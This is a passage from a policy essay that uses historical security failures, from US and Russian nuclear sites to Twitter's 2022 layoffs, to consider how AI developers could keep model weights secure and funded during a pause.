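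Both panels also had reasons to blame lost status. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* argues that the reviewers were promoting the nuclear mission while investigating it, and so overlooked the most effective fix, which was to take nuclear weapons off the bomber bases. Similarly, a developer can delete copies of the weights that it doesn't need, or even the whole model.

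The 1998 panel heard the same pessimism about nuclear careers from Navy sailors. Yet the Navy kept up "credible stewardship" of its weapons, according to Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009). It had kept a dedicated nuclear organization, little changed since 1957 and led by an admiral, and its missile submarines went on patrolling almost as before. Poor career prospects alone are probably not enough to ruin security. They seem to do most damage when the organization has also broken up its specialist unit and stopped practicing.

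### Reform and the cheating at Malmstrom

The Air Force removed seven leaders over the flight and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. In June 2008 Gates forced out the service's civilian and military heads, citing both the Minot flight and a shipment of missile parts sent to Taiwan in place of helicopter batteries. The three main reviews of the flight had already produced 132 recommendations. In August 2009 a new Global Strike Command, focused mainly on nuclear weapons, began to take over the bombers and land-based missiles. Four years later General Robert Kehler, the head of US Strategic Command, told reporters that "perfection is really the standard when we talk about nuclear weapons."

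In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on proficiency tests. Agents had found test material on officers' phones while investigating drug use (Harper, 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the case eventually implicated 100 officers, about half of the base's launch crews, though the allegations against nine did not hold up. Investigators concluded that 79 had cheated or had known about it and kept quiet (Jacobson, 2014, *ICBM FORCE LEADERS REMOVED FROM COMMAND IN CHEATING SCANDAL*). Nine commanders lost their posts and the head of the wing resigned.

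The fault at Malmstrom was mostly different from the one at Minot, where people skipped checks that nobody seemed to value. Malmstrom's commanders cared intensely about test scores and pressed young officers for high marks "while tacitly condoning" rule-bending, according to the investigators' report as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Oversight had not relaxed either, unlike in the cycle that Representative DeGette described after the Y-12 break-in. About three and a half years after the Minot flight, a Defense Science Board panel found progress but recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units, as Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board*. That advice suggests that the correction had already gone too far.

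The reforms may even have contributed. In 2008 the Defense Science Board called for a "no defects" culture, and an officer who expects one mistake to end a career has good reason to hide it. But the pressure for high scores may be older than the reforms.

There were also some signs of renewed erosion. Malmstrom had failed a safety and security inspection the year before, according to PBS's *four librarians core nuclear cheating ring*. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force* quotes Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, conceding that "we do have systemic issues in our missile community". Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered an internal review of the nuclear forces and asked Welch, who had led the 2007 inquiry, and the retired admiral John Harvey to conduct a 90-day external review (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015).

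Cheating on a test deprives commanders of a way to find out whether their crews know the job, even if it doesn't make a missile less secure that day. A developer's drills could become uninformative in the same way. If managers base bonuses on the share of staged thefts that staff detect, colleagues will be tempted to warn one another, much as Y-12's guards received test answers in advance. Managers would learn more by rewarding people who report their own mistakes and looking more closely at any team that never reports one.

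### Careers in a paused company

A developer that withholds one model while selling others could come to resemble the bomber force. Its security engineers could choose between working on products that customers use, where they would see their work launched, and guarding the files of a model that nobody uses. Managers would be tempted to borrow the best engineers for urgent product work, as the Air Force borrowed people for its wars. Temporary transfers like Anthropic's in spring 2026 suit a short repair effort, but a pause of several years would need people who stay in their security jobs.

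Engineers can also resign more easily than officers, and rivals would want to hire them. More than a decade passed between the dissolution of Strategic Air Command and the Minot flight, and a company whose staff change jobs every few years would probably have less time before a similar lapse. But a company can raise salaries quickly, which a military service can't.

There are good reasons to expect withheld weights to keep their status longer than the bombers did. The Air Force lost interest in its deterrent after its main enemy collapsed, whereas states are still trying to steal leading AI models. Many able people would find it interesting to defend a famous model against intelligence services, and in a complete pause no product launches would draw them away.

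But nuclear weapons were the most dangerous things the Air Force owned, and that didn't help the careers of the people who looked after them. A model's fame may also fade. If rivals keep working, a remarkable model could be ordinary after three years, though it would then be less worth stealing. An industry-wide pause is more worrying, because the weights could remain valuable long after guarding them had stopped seeming important.

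Schlesinger's task force proposed that the Air Force treat people in key nuclear posts as "deployed in place", so that promotion boards would give them the same credit as colleagues who had gone overseas. An AI developer could easily adopt this remedy by giving a year of guarding weights the same credit towards promotion as shipping a product. To check whether it does so in practice, an outside evaluator could compare promotion rates for security and product staff, ask about the rank of the person whose main daily job is protecting the weights, and count how many of the guards on the staff list are actually at work.

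## Russian nuclear sites when the money ran out in the 1990s

In Russia in the 1990s, guards at some nuclear sites went months without wages, whereas the US Air Force kept paying its nuclear personnel even as it let their work lose status. Russia had about 675 metric tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside its weapons, spread over dozens of sites. A bomb takes only a few kilograms of plutonium or several times as much uranium. These figures come from a 1999 report by a committee of the US National Research Council (chapter 1, *Importance of Modern MPC&A Systems in Russia*). MPC&A stands for material protection, control and accounting.

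### Closed cities and handwritten ledgers

The Soviet Union guarded its nuclear material tightly, mainly by controlling people. Nuclear workers had good pay and high status, the KGB watched them, and large guard forces controlled travel into and out of closed cities and the plants inside them. Orlov (1997), in *Preventing the Threat of Nuclear Terrorism*, also credits the country's sealed borders and stable politics. A thief would have struggled to get stolen uranium out of town, let alone find a foreign buyer, so a radiation detector at the factory gate would have added little security.

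Careful accounting seemed just as unnecessary. Facilities relied mostly on handwritten records, and some reportedly kept material off the books so they could always meet their production quotas. According to Frontline's *Loose Nukes* (1996), Soviet nuclear facilities never took comprehensive inventories, and the first ones began only with American help. At a research institute in Obninsk, a town near Moscow, staff handled about 70,000 small disks of nuclear material, fewer than 100 of which would have been enough for a crude bomb. Gennady Pshakin, who coordinated safeguards at the institute, said his colleagues had talked about attack and war but never about a threat from inside.

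When the state lost control over people, these sites had few other defenses. They also had no reliable baseline to tell whether anything was missing. US intelligence agencies said in 1997 that the Russians might not know where all their material was.

### Unpaid guards and dead alarms

In the early 1990s Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy told its institutes to become self-supporting. Security brought in no money, so the institutes gave it low priority. Guards could no longer count on their wages, and private security firms hired away reliable ones. Frontline reported that by late 1996 workers at one weapons laboratory had gone six months without pay.

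The worst period began in the summer of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its foreign debts and devalued the ruble. *Loose Nukes Fears* (Bunn, 1998) collects reports of conditions at nuclear sites that autumn. The atomic energy minister said that the government owed his ministry more than $170 million and had sent nothing for two months. Some guards left their posts to look for food, and others were reluctant to patrol because they had no winter uniforms. Some facilities lost electricity because they hadn't paid their bills, which shut down alarms, cameras and radiation detectors. Elsewhere, newly installed equipment stood idle because nobody could pay to maintain it. As at Y-12, frequent false alarms annoyed the guards, who at some sites switched the alarms off or cut the cables.

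In September 1998 the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow showed American visitors an unguarded building that contained 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The institute said it couldn't afford a guard's salary of $200 a month. Two years earlier, Frontline had filmed another of the institute's buildings, where new US-assisted protection was complete.

Bunn, who studies nuclear security, took most of these cases from newspapers and conference papers and called them anecdotes, so they can't show how many sites were affected. But the Research Council's committee also heard of guards leaving to find food, and it thought poor morale and inattention were widespread in the Russian security forces. Joint US-Russian projects began only in 1994, so any equipment they supplied was at most about four years old when it fell idle.

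### The Luch theft of 1992

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, had worked for more than 25 years at Luch, a nuclear plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow. Between May and September 1992 he stole 1,538 grams of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90%, which was too little for a bomb. He explained how he did it in a 1996 Frontline interview titled *Yuri Smirnov*, which has the wrong first name.

Smirnov weighed the uranium he worked with and kept the records himself. The plant accepted that processing would lose about 3% of the material. By working neatly, he could lose less than that and keep the difference, up to about 1% a month, so the plant's books still balanced when he had finished. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he filled a vial with about 60 grams, wiped it clean and put it in his pocket. At home he emptied it into a jar on his balcony. He must have needed about 25 vials. The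 exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched his bag.

The police caught Smirnov by accident. On October 9 he was at the Podolsk station, on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer, when he met some neighbors whom the police suspected of stealing batteries. The police arrested the whole group, and Smirnov told the officers what was in his lead containers. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* instead reports that the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. In both versions, the plant had not noticed that it had lost any uranium. Smirnov had hoped to make about $500, two years' salary, and wanted a new refrigerator and stove. A court gave him three years' probation.

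An inventory can reveal a theft if the missing item is easy to count. Thieves took a 280-kilogram fuel assembly from the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania, and staff discovered the loss during a routine count in 1993, according to Ewell (1998) in *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995*.

Russia was slow to correct the weaknesses that Smirnov had used. In *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (1995), Mytsykov, an aide to Russia's general prosecutor, describes a 1994 review that found unmarked containers and poor accounting in one of Luch's stores. At Mayak, a much larger plant, the normal processing loss ranged from 0.08% to 0.85%. A loss of up to 8.5 kilograms per ton processed would therefore have looked normal, and that is enough plutonium for a bomb. Mytsykov thought that Russian protection was generally adequate, but that improvements were coming far too slowly because of a lack of money.

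Someone could steal a model's weights in the same gradual way. A monitor that ignores transfers below 10 gigabytes a day would let a patient insider copy a terabyte in a little over three months, so the monitor needs to add up transfers over a long period. Smirnov was effectively his own auditor. To avoid that, someone without access to the weights should check the totals.

### The naval fuel theft of 1993

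Sevmorput is a shipyard near Murmansk where the Russian navy stored fuel for its nuclear submarines. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'*, a naval officer stole some of it one night in November 1993 after his brother, who worked at the yard, told him it was poorly guarded. He climbed through a hole in the fence, cut a padlock with a hacksaw and took parts of three fuel assemblies. *The Real Threat of Nuclear Smuggling* (Williams and Woessner, 1996) reports that each assembly held 4.5 kilograms of enriched uranium, but Ewell gives 4.5 kilograms as the total, at 20% enrichment, which agrees with the Monitor's figure of ten pounds.

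The store had no alarms or lighting, and few guards. Mikhail Kulik, who investigated the theft, wrote that "even potatoes are probably much better guarded today than radioactive materials." The thieves hid the fuel in a garage for about seven months. In June 1994 the brother of one suspect asked a co-worker to help find a buyer for the fuel, and the co-worker told the authorities. The two main thieves received sentences of three and a half years.

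An alarm might not have been enough. Four months earlier, at the naval base of Andreeva Guba on the same coast, thieves had taken 1.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 36% from a store with an alarm and a round-the-clock guard. Frontline's *Andreeva Guba* reports that the guard on duty was one of the thieves. The thieves clipped the exposed alarm wire along the ground and pried off the padlock. Suspicion fell on the guard immediately, and investigators soon recovered the uranium.

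The thieves at Luch and Sevmorput both stole uranium before they had a buyer, and the authorities caught them as they tried to find one. An AI developer can't count on thieves making a similar mistake, because the most dangerous thief would probably be working for a government that had already asked for the model weights.

### Money or political collapse

These thefts are weaker evidence about security budgets than they first appear. Luch had no detectors to begin with, so it hadn't removed them to save money. Smirnov blamed inflation, which had left his salary far behind prices, and said that nobody at the plant had considered stealing uranium before the economic reforms of 1992. The economy gave him a motive, and the end of Soviet controls made it realistic to look around Moscow for foreign firms that might buy the uranium. At Sevmorput, tight budgets may have caused the shortage of guards,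 but the lack of alarms was probably an older weakness.

The autumn of 1998 is better evidence about the effect of money because the political system had not recently collapsed. The same president was in office before and after the financial crash, and some sites had better equipment than ever. Payments stopped, and within months some guards had no food and some alarms had lost electricity.

But most of the confirmed thefts happened in the earlier period. Ewell counts seven clear cases involving weapons-usable material between 1992 and 1994, and none from 1995 to 1997. The Research Council's committee knew of no later confirmed case when it reported in 1999. The political disorder of the early 1990s may have been more dangerous than the poverty of 1998, or American help may have begun to work by then. Ewell also suggests less comforting explanations: smugglers may have become more skilled,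 governments may have kept cases secret, and Western intelligence services may have searched less actively after a public outcry in Germany over an undercover operation that brought plutonium to Munich on a passenger flight.

The troops guarding Russia's nuclear warheads were also short of money. In October 1998 the general responsible for warhead security said that his troops had been paid only through July and had no priority over other soldiers. Yet US intelligence agencies concluded in an *Annual Report to Congress* that Russia had kept control of its warheads, although falling military budgets had put the system under stress. Late wages evidently don't always lead to theft. Warheads are easier to count than uranium powder, and a dedicated military directorate guarded them, which may have helped keep them secure.

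### American money for Russian guards

The US Department of Energy ran the main program to improve protection at Russian nuclear sites, with some early money from the Department of Defense. The program's total budget rose from $10.5 million in fiscal 1994 to $140 million in fiscal 1999, and it had spent about $384 million by January 1999. About half of the funding was going to American organizations at that time. At some sites, the program replaced rusty padlocks with vaults, detectors and video monitors. One site, Luch, moved hundreds of kilograms of nuclear material from dozens of buildings into six locations, which made it cheaper to guard.

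Progress was slower than the department had hoped. By February 2000 it had installed security systems in 113 of the 332 buildings that needed them in Russia and other former Soviet states, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* audit of that year. Most of the 113 held only small amounts of material. GAO's February 2001 audit, also titled *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, reported that the department was improving security for 192 tons, but that Russian secrecy was delaying work on several hundred tons more. In 2007 GAO criticized the department for counting buildings as "secured" after only limited upgrades. Russia was still refusing access to two sites with vast amounts of material.

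The department had planned to reduce its role after 1998, finish the first upgrades by 2002 and leave Russia to run the systems. The Research Council's committee called this schedule completely unrealistic and recommended spending $145 million a year for at least five more years. In findings that the National Academies published with the 1999 report, the committee named only two programs that seemed highly likely to have lasting Russian funding. One protected fresh naval fuel, and the other, at a research institute in Dubna, got part of its money from the German government.

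The committee also heard that some Russian teams worked hard before an American visit and then slackened until the next chance of a contract. The department held commissioning ceremonies for new systems, which could give the impression that the job was done, though American tests found flaws in supposedly complete systems. But the committee saw a growing group of Russian specialists who took professional pride in the work, and it thought Russian organizations generally carried out their contracts well.

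Until the 1998 crisis, the department had spent mostly on installing equipment and very little on operating it. That winter it spent about $600,000 on emergency help for guards, who needed food and warm clothing. This was less than 0.5 percent of the program's budget for the year, but without guards to respond, the alarms bought with the rest of the money would have been useless. The committee called the emergency aid a necessary start and recommended paying more of the operating costs and making the guards' benefits conditional on training and simulated break-ins.

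*Managing Military Uranium and Plutonium*, a 1997 study by Bunn and John Holdren, argues that even a far larger budget couldn't have modernized the system quickly, because staff need time to get into the habit of following new procedures scrupulously.

### After the aid stopped

The United States and Russia sharply reduced their cooperation in 2014, the year Russia first invaded Ukraine, before they had finished all the planned upgrades. By then the sites had generally become better at sustaining their security systems, although American records still showed concerns, according to the news site HSToday's summary of a later GAO audit. This suggests that the most pessimistic predictions of 1999 were wrong, at least while the aid lasted. Russia also had much more money by 2014 than in 1998, so its economic recovery may have contributed as much to the improvement as the design of the program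 did.

Outsiders know little about what happened next. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) could not establish how far Russia had maintained the upgrades the United States paid for. In GAO's *Russian Nuclear Material Safety* (2020), David Trimble mentioned a concern that Russian sites did not focus enough on threats from insiders. Soviet security had the same weakness, so twenty years of American advice may not have corrected it.

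In 2019 prosecutors in Murmansk found poor protection against terrorism at three nuclear waste sites and asked a court to order extra barriers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Prosecutors Find Insufficient Anti-Terrorist Protection at Murmansk Nuclear Waste Sites* (2019). One of the three was Andreeva Bay, where the guard had helped to steal fuel in 1993. The finding is a bad sign, but it covers only waste stores and doesn't show how well Russia was protecting its weapons material elsewhere.

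### Outside funding for a paused developer

To stay secure, an AI developer must keep paying wages, electricity bills and maintenance contracts long after it has bought the cameras and built the walls. If the money stops, the equipment will still be there when an inspector visits, but it may not be working. Unpaid wages are even more dangerous, because they give the people with access a reason to steal.

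A developer has two advantages over a Russian institute. It can delete the weights if it can no longer afford to protect them, whereas an institute can't destroy tons of uranium. It can also keep encrypted weights on disconnected drives, so the files would stay unreadable even if a power cut disabled the alarms. But managers might refuse to delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, particularly if it were the company's most valuable remaining asset, and creditors might try to block the deletion.

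The American program suggests that somebody else can pay when the owner can't. The United States funded Russian security because leaked nuclear material would have endangered it, and a government might pay to protect a bankrupt developer's weights for the same reason. The government should expect to cover wages and other running costs as well as new equipment. It would also need to inspect the site, which the developer might resist to protect its trade secrets, much as Russia kept Americans out of its most sensitive buildings.

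Aid can also create a bad incentive. The Research Council's committee found that Russian facilities wanted to keep their nuclear material partly because it qualified them for American money. Similarly, if a government paid a developer for each protected copy of the weights, the developer could be discouraged from deleting copies it didn't need. The government could avoid this by paying a fixed sum, on condition that the developer first reduced the number of copies.

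The hardest problem to prevent is a funder leaving for reasons unrelated to security. The invasion of Ukraine disrupted the Russian program whether or not individual sites were ready to manage alone. A developer could reduce this risk by putting several years of guarding costs into a trust at the start of a pause, while it still had revenue, under rules that stopped managers from spending the money on anything else. The trust would also need to cover the final year, including the cost of deleting the weights if nobody would pay for another year.

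## Security spending when revenue falls: Twitter and the AI developers

Twitter, operating in a rich country with a working government, lost much of its advertising and more than half its staff in the last weeks of 2022. A paused AI developer is more likely to face that kind of trouble than the kind that sent Russian guards out looking for food. The case is also unusually well documented. Twitter was under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to maintain a security program, so the agency could question former employees under oath about what had happened to the program.

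### The takeover and the cuts

Elon Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022, and later renamed it X. In December its revenue and adjusted earnings were both about 40% lower than a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Hindu, and advertisers' spending on the site was down 71%. Revenue at the British subsidiary fell from £205.3 million in 2022 to £69.1 million in 2023, according to filed accounts reported by Fortune (2025). Most of the lost advertising has not come back. Twitter took in $4.4 billion in 2022, about 90% of it from advertising, while X sold $1.8 billion of advertising in 2025, according to Social Media Today. Engadget's *We just got our first real look* puts advertising revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $367 million, about 14% less than a year earlier.

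The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), filed that September, gives the fullest public account of the staff cuts. Musk ordered at least five rounds by mid-December 2022. The first, on November 4, removed about half the workforce. He then told the remaining employees to confirm in writing that they wanted to work for a "hardcore" version of the company, and treated silence as a resignation. Nearly half of the team responsible for security, governance, risk and compliance left.

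Chief information security officer Lea Kissner resigned within days of the first layoffs, along with chief privacy officer Damien Kieran and chief compliance officer Marianne Fogarty. They had been the last members of the committee that kept the company's data practices in line with the FTC's order.

Twitter is good evidence of what happens to security when an owner cuts costs very fast. It is weaker evidence that falling revenue causes such cuts, although Musk did warn in November that the company might go bankrupt. He made the largest cut eight days after the takeover, before most of the lost advertising could have appeared in the accounts. Fortune also attributes the loss largely to advertisers' worries about brand security and content moderation, so some of them left because of his management.

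### Safeguards without owners

In security, a "control" is a single safeguard, such as a monthly check of who can open a database. Each control should have an owner, an employee who makes sure it works. Kissner testified that after the departures about half of the controls in Twitter's information security program had no owner. Kieran put the share for the privacy program at about 37%.

After the person who owns a security control leaves, software can keep enforcing a password rule for years, but nobody is responsible for noticing if the software breaks. A check that a person has to carry out probably stops at once. The written security program stays the same, so an outsider who read only the documents would see no erosion.

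The filing also describes pressure to grant access. In December Musk reportedly told staff to give an outside journalist "full access to everything at Twitter", and employees began preparing a company laptop and an account with unusually broad privileges. Longtime security staff intervened, and the journalist worked through insiders instead. Seth Wilson, who had run threat management, received a screenshot of a text message in which Musk ordered immediate access to certain systems for an executive assistant and said to fire anyone who stood in the way. Wilson thought the assistant's job didn't justify the access.

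A model's weights would be exposed to the same pressure. Rules about who may open a file depend on employees who can refuse a powerful person, and refusing is harder after several rounds of layoffs. At Twitter, experienced staff who had survived the cuts limited the journalist's access. If they had left too, the journalist might well have got the account.

In another incident that month, Twitter moved servers between data centers without wiping them. Company policy prohibited data from leaving a data center, so staff had to wipe servers before a move. Musk ordered this move within days or weeks, which was too little time to work out a process that followed the policy. A paused developer would have a similar reason to hurry, because giving up a half-empty building saves rent, and the disks it moved might hold an old checkpoint that nobody remembered.

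Twitter's outside inspection failed as well. The FTC's order required an independent assessment by July 2023, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young had agreed to start work on site in January. Twitter repeatedly said it didn't have the staff to help. The firm's main contact at Twitter changed six times in two months, and by February its partner David Roque was wondering whether anyone senior could vouch for the program. Ernst & Young resigned that month. The cuts had removed many of the people who would normally have reported the resulting damage. Roque testified that the entire internal audit team had gone.

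### How much the cuts explain

Twitter's security was in doubt long before Musk bought the company. In 2011 the FTC accused Twitter of misleading users about its protections, after several intruders exploited weaknesses to reach private information. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $150 million to settle government allegations that it had used phone numbers and email addresses collected for security purposes to target advertising. Two months before the takeover, the press published a complaint by Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, who alleged that about half of its servers ran outdated software. Twitter replied that his account was full of inaccuracies.

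Kissner's testimony supports this. She said the cuts had hindered improvements in how the company managed, restricted and deleted data, which means this work was unfinished when Musk took over. Some of the weaknesses the FTC found predated the takeover, and nobody was left to fix them.

The filing is also one side's argument. Government lawyers chose the passages to win a motion, the employees who testified had all left the company, and the testimony is not a court's finding. *Another Elon Musk book dropped on Tuesday* (Morris, 2023) reports that X told the court the investigation had "spiraled out of control and become tainted by bias". Roque testified that he felt the FTC was trying to influence the assessment before it started, but he said he resigned because of the shortage of time and staff and the turnover among executives.

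X gave a fuller reply in May 2026, when it asked the FTC to cancel the order. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) says that the company has built an entirely new security program with new staff. It also says that X's new assessor, FTI Consulting, found that X had "implemented and maintained" the program the order requires, and reported no material noncompliance. These findings come from X's partly redacted summary of FTI's assessment, which covers May 2023 to May 2025. If FTI is right about that period and Kissner is right about November 2022, as may be the case, the company recovered with far less advertising revenue than before, and the worst period lasted months.

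An AI developer could lose a model's weights for good within a few months, so a later recovery like Twitter's would help it little. Twitter's recovery also happened under a binding order, which X now wants to escape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that a company shouldn't shed its obligations by changing its name (Budington, 2026, *EFF and Allies*). X says that complying has cost it close to $17 million since 2022. That is less than 1% of its advertising sales in 2025 alone, which suggests that managers will resent even a cheap security obligation if it produces nothing they can sell.

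Most companies do not cut security this way when business slows. In a 2023 survey by IANS Research, which sells advice to heads of security, and the recruitment firm Artico Search, security budgets had grown by an average of 6%, after 17% the year before. ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, found in its 2024 survey that 37% of respondents had experienced budget cuts and 25% had seen layoffs in their departments. All three organizations earn money from the security profession and have some interest in drawing attention to a shortage. Even so, the surveys show slower budget growth, with cuts at a sizable minority of companies. They are weak evidence about a company whose revenue stops altogether.

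### The Gordon-Loeb model

Economists have a standard way to work out how much a company should spend on security if it cares only about its own costs. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland proposed it in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. The method starts from v, the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing extra, and L, what a breach would cost the company.

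Suppose that spending an amount z reduces the probability of a breach to v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar then reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company's expected total cost is what it spends plus the loss it still risks:

z + vL/(αz + 1).

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives the best level of spending:

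z = (√(vαL) − 1)/α.

Suppose a developer that spends nothing extra has a 25% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and α is 0.01 per $1 million, so the first $100 million halves the risk. These numbers are invented because nobody has published real ones for model weights.

| The developer's own loss from a theft | Best yearly spending | Remaining risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $400 million | 5% |
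| $1.6 billion | $100 million | 12.5% |
| $400 million or less | Nothing | 25% |

The developer's own loss could fall in this way because a theft hurts a company mainly through its sales. While a model is on the market, a stolen copy could let a rival undercut the price, but a withheld model has no customers to lose. Managers who followed the formula would then cut security spending by three quarters and accept two and a half times the risk, without being careless or breaking any rule.

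The harm a theft would do to other people doesn't shrink when the model stops earning. Suppose a theft would also do $50 billion of damage to them, for example through cyberattacks. The company's budget cut then saves it $300 million but raises other people's expected losses by $3.75 billion a year, from $2.5 billion to $6.25 billion. If the company counted everyone's losses, its best budget would fall only from about $1.12 billion to about $1.04 billion.

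The model's best-known result is that, for two broad classes of formula, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains. An AI developer should be wary of treating this ceiling as a rule for its budget, because it applies to whatever losses the company chooses to count, and some other formulas allow much higher spending. The model also assumes that attackers don't react to the defenses, but the state agencies at the top of RAND's scale can certainly try harder. When economists let attackers choose how hard to try, the best level of spending generally goes up.

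A developer may still have a lot to lose if a model it has withheld is stolen. It may expect to sell the model after the pause, and a theft would reduce those sales. A court might make the developer pay for damage done with a stolen copy. A government could also refuse to let a company resume work if it had been careless with its weights, and avoiding that refusal might be worth more than $10 billion to a developer waiting for permission.

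These pressures seem strong enough to keep L high in the early part of a pause, but I would expect them to weaken.

The value of future sales depends on the model still being competitive when the pause ends, which becomes less likely every year if rivals keep working. Liability matters only to a company with assets to lose. A developer with $500 million left can't pay $50 billion in damages, so a court can add at most $500 million to its loss.

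Twitter's experience also suggests that a company can't easily restore security after cutting it, although the formula assumes it can. Once half the controls had no owner, new staff hired with a restored budget would still have had to find out what their predecessors had been checking.

### What each kind of pause does to revenue

A pause's effect on a developer's budget depends mostly on what the developer can still sell. It could withhold one model while selling others, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It could stop developing more capable models, alone or with its rivals, but keep selling its existing ones. Or a government could ban both the development of more capable models and the sale of existing ones.

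| Pause | Revenue | Main threat to the security budget |
|---|---|---|
| One model withheld | Almost unchanged | Low priority beside products that earn money |
| Freeze at the frontier | Continues, but may stop growing | Nervous investors and departing staff |
| Ban on sales | Stops | Bankruptcy |

Anthropic had to publish its finances before selling shares. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times that of a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million, and the business generated $3.9 billion in cash. The share offering raised another $81 billion in November.

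OpenAI depends more on outside money. In the third quarter, its revenue was $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent about $2 for every dollar of revenue. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before.

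Either company could afford to guard one withheld model. The $400 million in the example is less than 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue and just over a tenth of the cash Anthropic generated in six months. The danger is that managers will choose not to spend it. A company with losses as large as OpenAI's has to look for savings, and guarding a model with no customers is an obvious expense to cut first.

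A freeze at the frontier has a less certain effect. Developers would save money on training, though one that froze alone would probably lose customers to rivals with newer models. Much of the saving may also be unavailable. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic has committed to $518 billion of computing power that it largely cannot cancel. Anthropic could use some of that capacity to serve customers or study its models, but it would still have to pay for the rest.

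Investors might also get scared, since they have paid for growth. They were already nervous in October and November 2026, when the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Anthropic still raised its $81 billion during that slump, so money was available to a developer that investors liked. Raising money would be harder during a freeze of several years. A falling share price can also hurt security directly, because employees who receive part of their pay in shares have more reason to leave.

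Anthropic's delay in November is a small piece of evidence on the other side. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement, and Ortutay reports that they closed 15.9% higher. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. But this was one company on one day, its existing models stayed on sale, and rumors of a breakthrough against encryption had circulated over the weekend. The rise is very weak evidence of how investors would react to a pause with no end date.

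A ban on sales would be far more serious. OpenAI would have no revenue to cover its costs, which were about $21 billion in the third quarter, though it could cut some of them. If Anthropic's computing commitments were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about $52 billion a year, and the proceeds of its share offering would last about 19 months. The actual schedule may be quite different, and suppliers might renegotiate to keep a customer from going bankrupt.

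The same $81 billion would pay for about 200 years of security at $400 million a year. Guarding the weights costs little compared with the developer's other bills, so whether security staff got paid would depend on who had first claim on the money. Google, for example, could be owed money by Anthropic while still controlling the doors and cameras around any weights in its own data centers.

### Keeping the guards paid

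The simplest protection is to set the money aside in a trust, as the loss of American aid to Russian sites suggests. Five years at $400 million a year would cost $2 billion, about 2.5% of what Anthropic raised in its offering. A developer that waited until two years into a ban might no longer be able to do this. The developer would also have to move the money while it was still clearly solvent, because creditors could otherwise try to recover it. US rules already require owners of nuclear reactors to provide in advance for the cost of dismantling them, often through trust funds outside the owners' control.

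A protected security budget alone would not have solved Twitter's problem. Its security staff left because of layoffs and an ultimatum, and a budget does nothing if the jobs it pays for are empty. Managers could also relabel ordinary computer maintenance as security and report that spending had held up. It would be better to protect specific security jobs as well as the budget. Independent trustees could release each quarter's money only after checking that every security control had a named owner who still worked at the company, and they could have the power to hire replacements if the company didn't.

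Escrow means handing something valuable to a third party who releases it only on agreed conditions. A developer could put the weights themselves in escrow by moving them to a specialist custodian or a government facility and deleting its own copies. Their security would then no longer depend on the company's finances or the whims of a new owner. But researchers could not study the model, and a custodian that held several companies' weights would be an extremely attractive target.

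A lighter version would put only the encryption key in escrow. The developer would keep the encrypted files, and several independent organizations would each hold a piece of the key. Most of them would have to agree before anyone could open the files, so an executive who demanded immediate access would have to persuade people who didn't work for the company. The key pieces are tiny and cheap to store, but each holder has to protect its piece for as long as the pause lasts. If too many holders lose their pieces, nobody can ever use the model again. The developer would consider that a serious loss, though some supporters of the pause might not.

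The Gordon-Loeb model straightforwardly justifies state funding, since other people bear most of the harm and the company won't pay to prevent it. But an unconditional grant could displace the company's own spending. In the example, a developer with $1.6 billion at stake wants $100 million of security in total. If the government provides $300 million, the developer has more than it wants and can cut its own contribution to zero. Total spending would then be $300 million instead of the $400 million the government expected. The government could avoid this by requiring the developer to keep up its own payments as a condition of the grant, although a bankrupt developer would have nothing to contribute.

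A government that banned sales would have an especially strong reason to pay for security, because the ban would have removed the revenue that funded it. It could provide the money in the same law, so that funding didn't depend on a new vote every year. It could also specify in the law who takes custody of the weights if the developer fails, and require their deletion if no one will take them. Without those provisions, a bankruptcy court might decide what happens to the weights, and its usual job is to get creditors the best price for what is left.

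## Unpatched software: Equifax, OpenBSD and flaws found by AI

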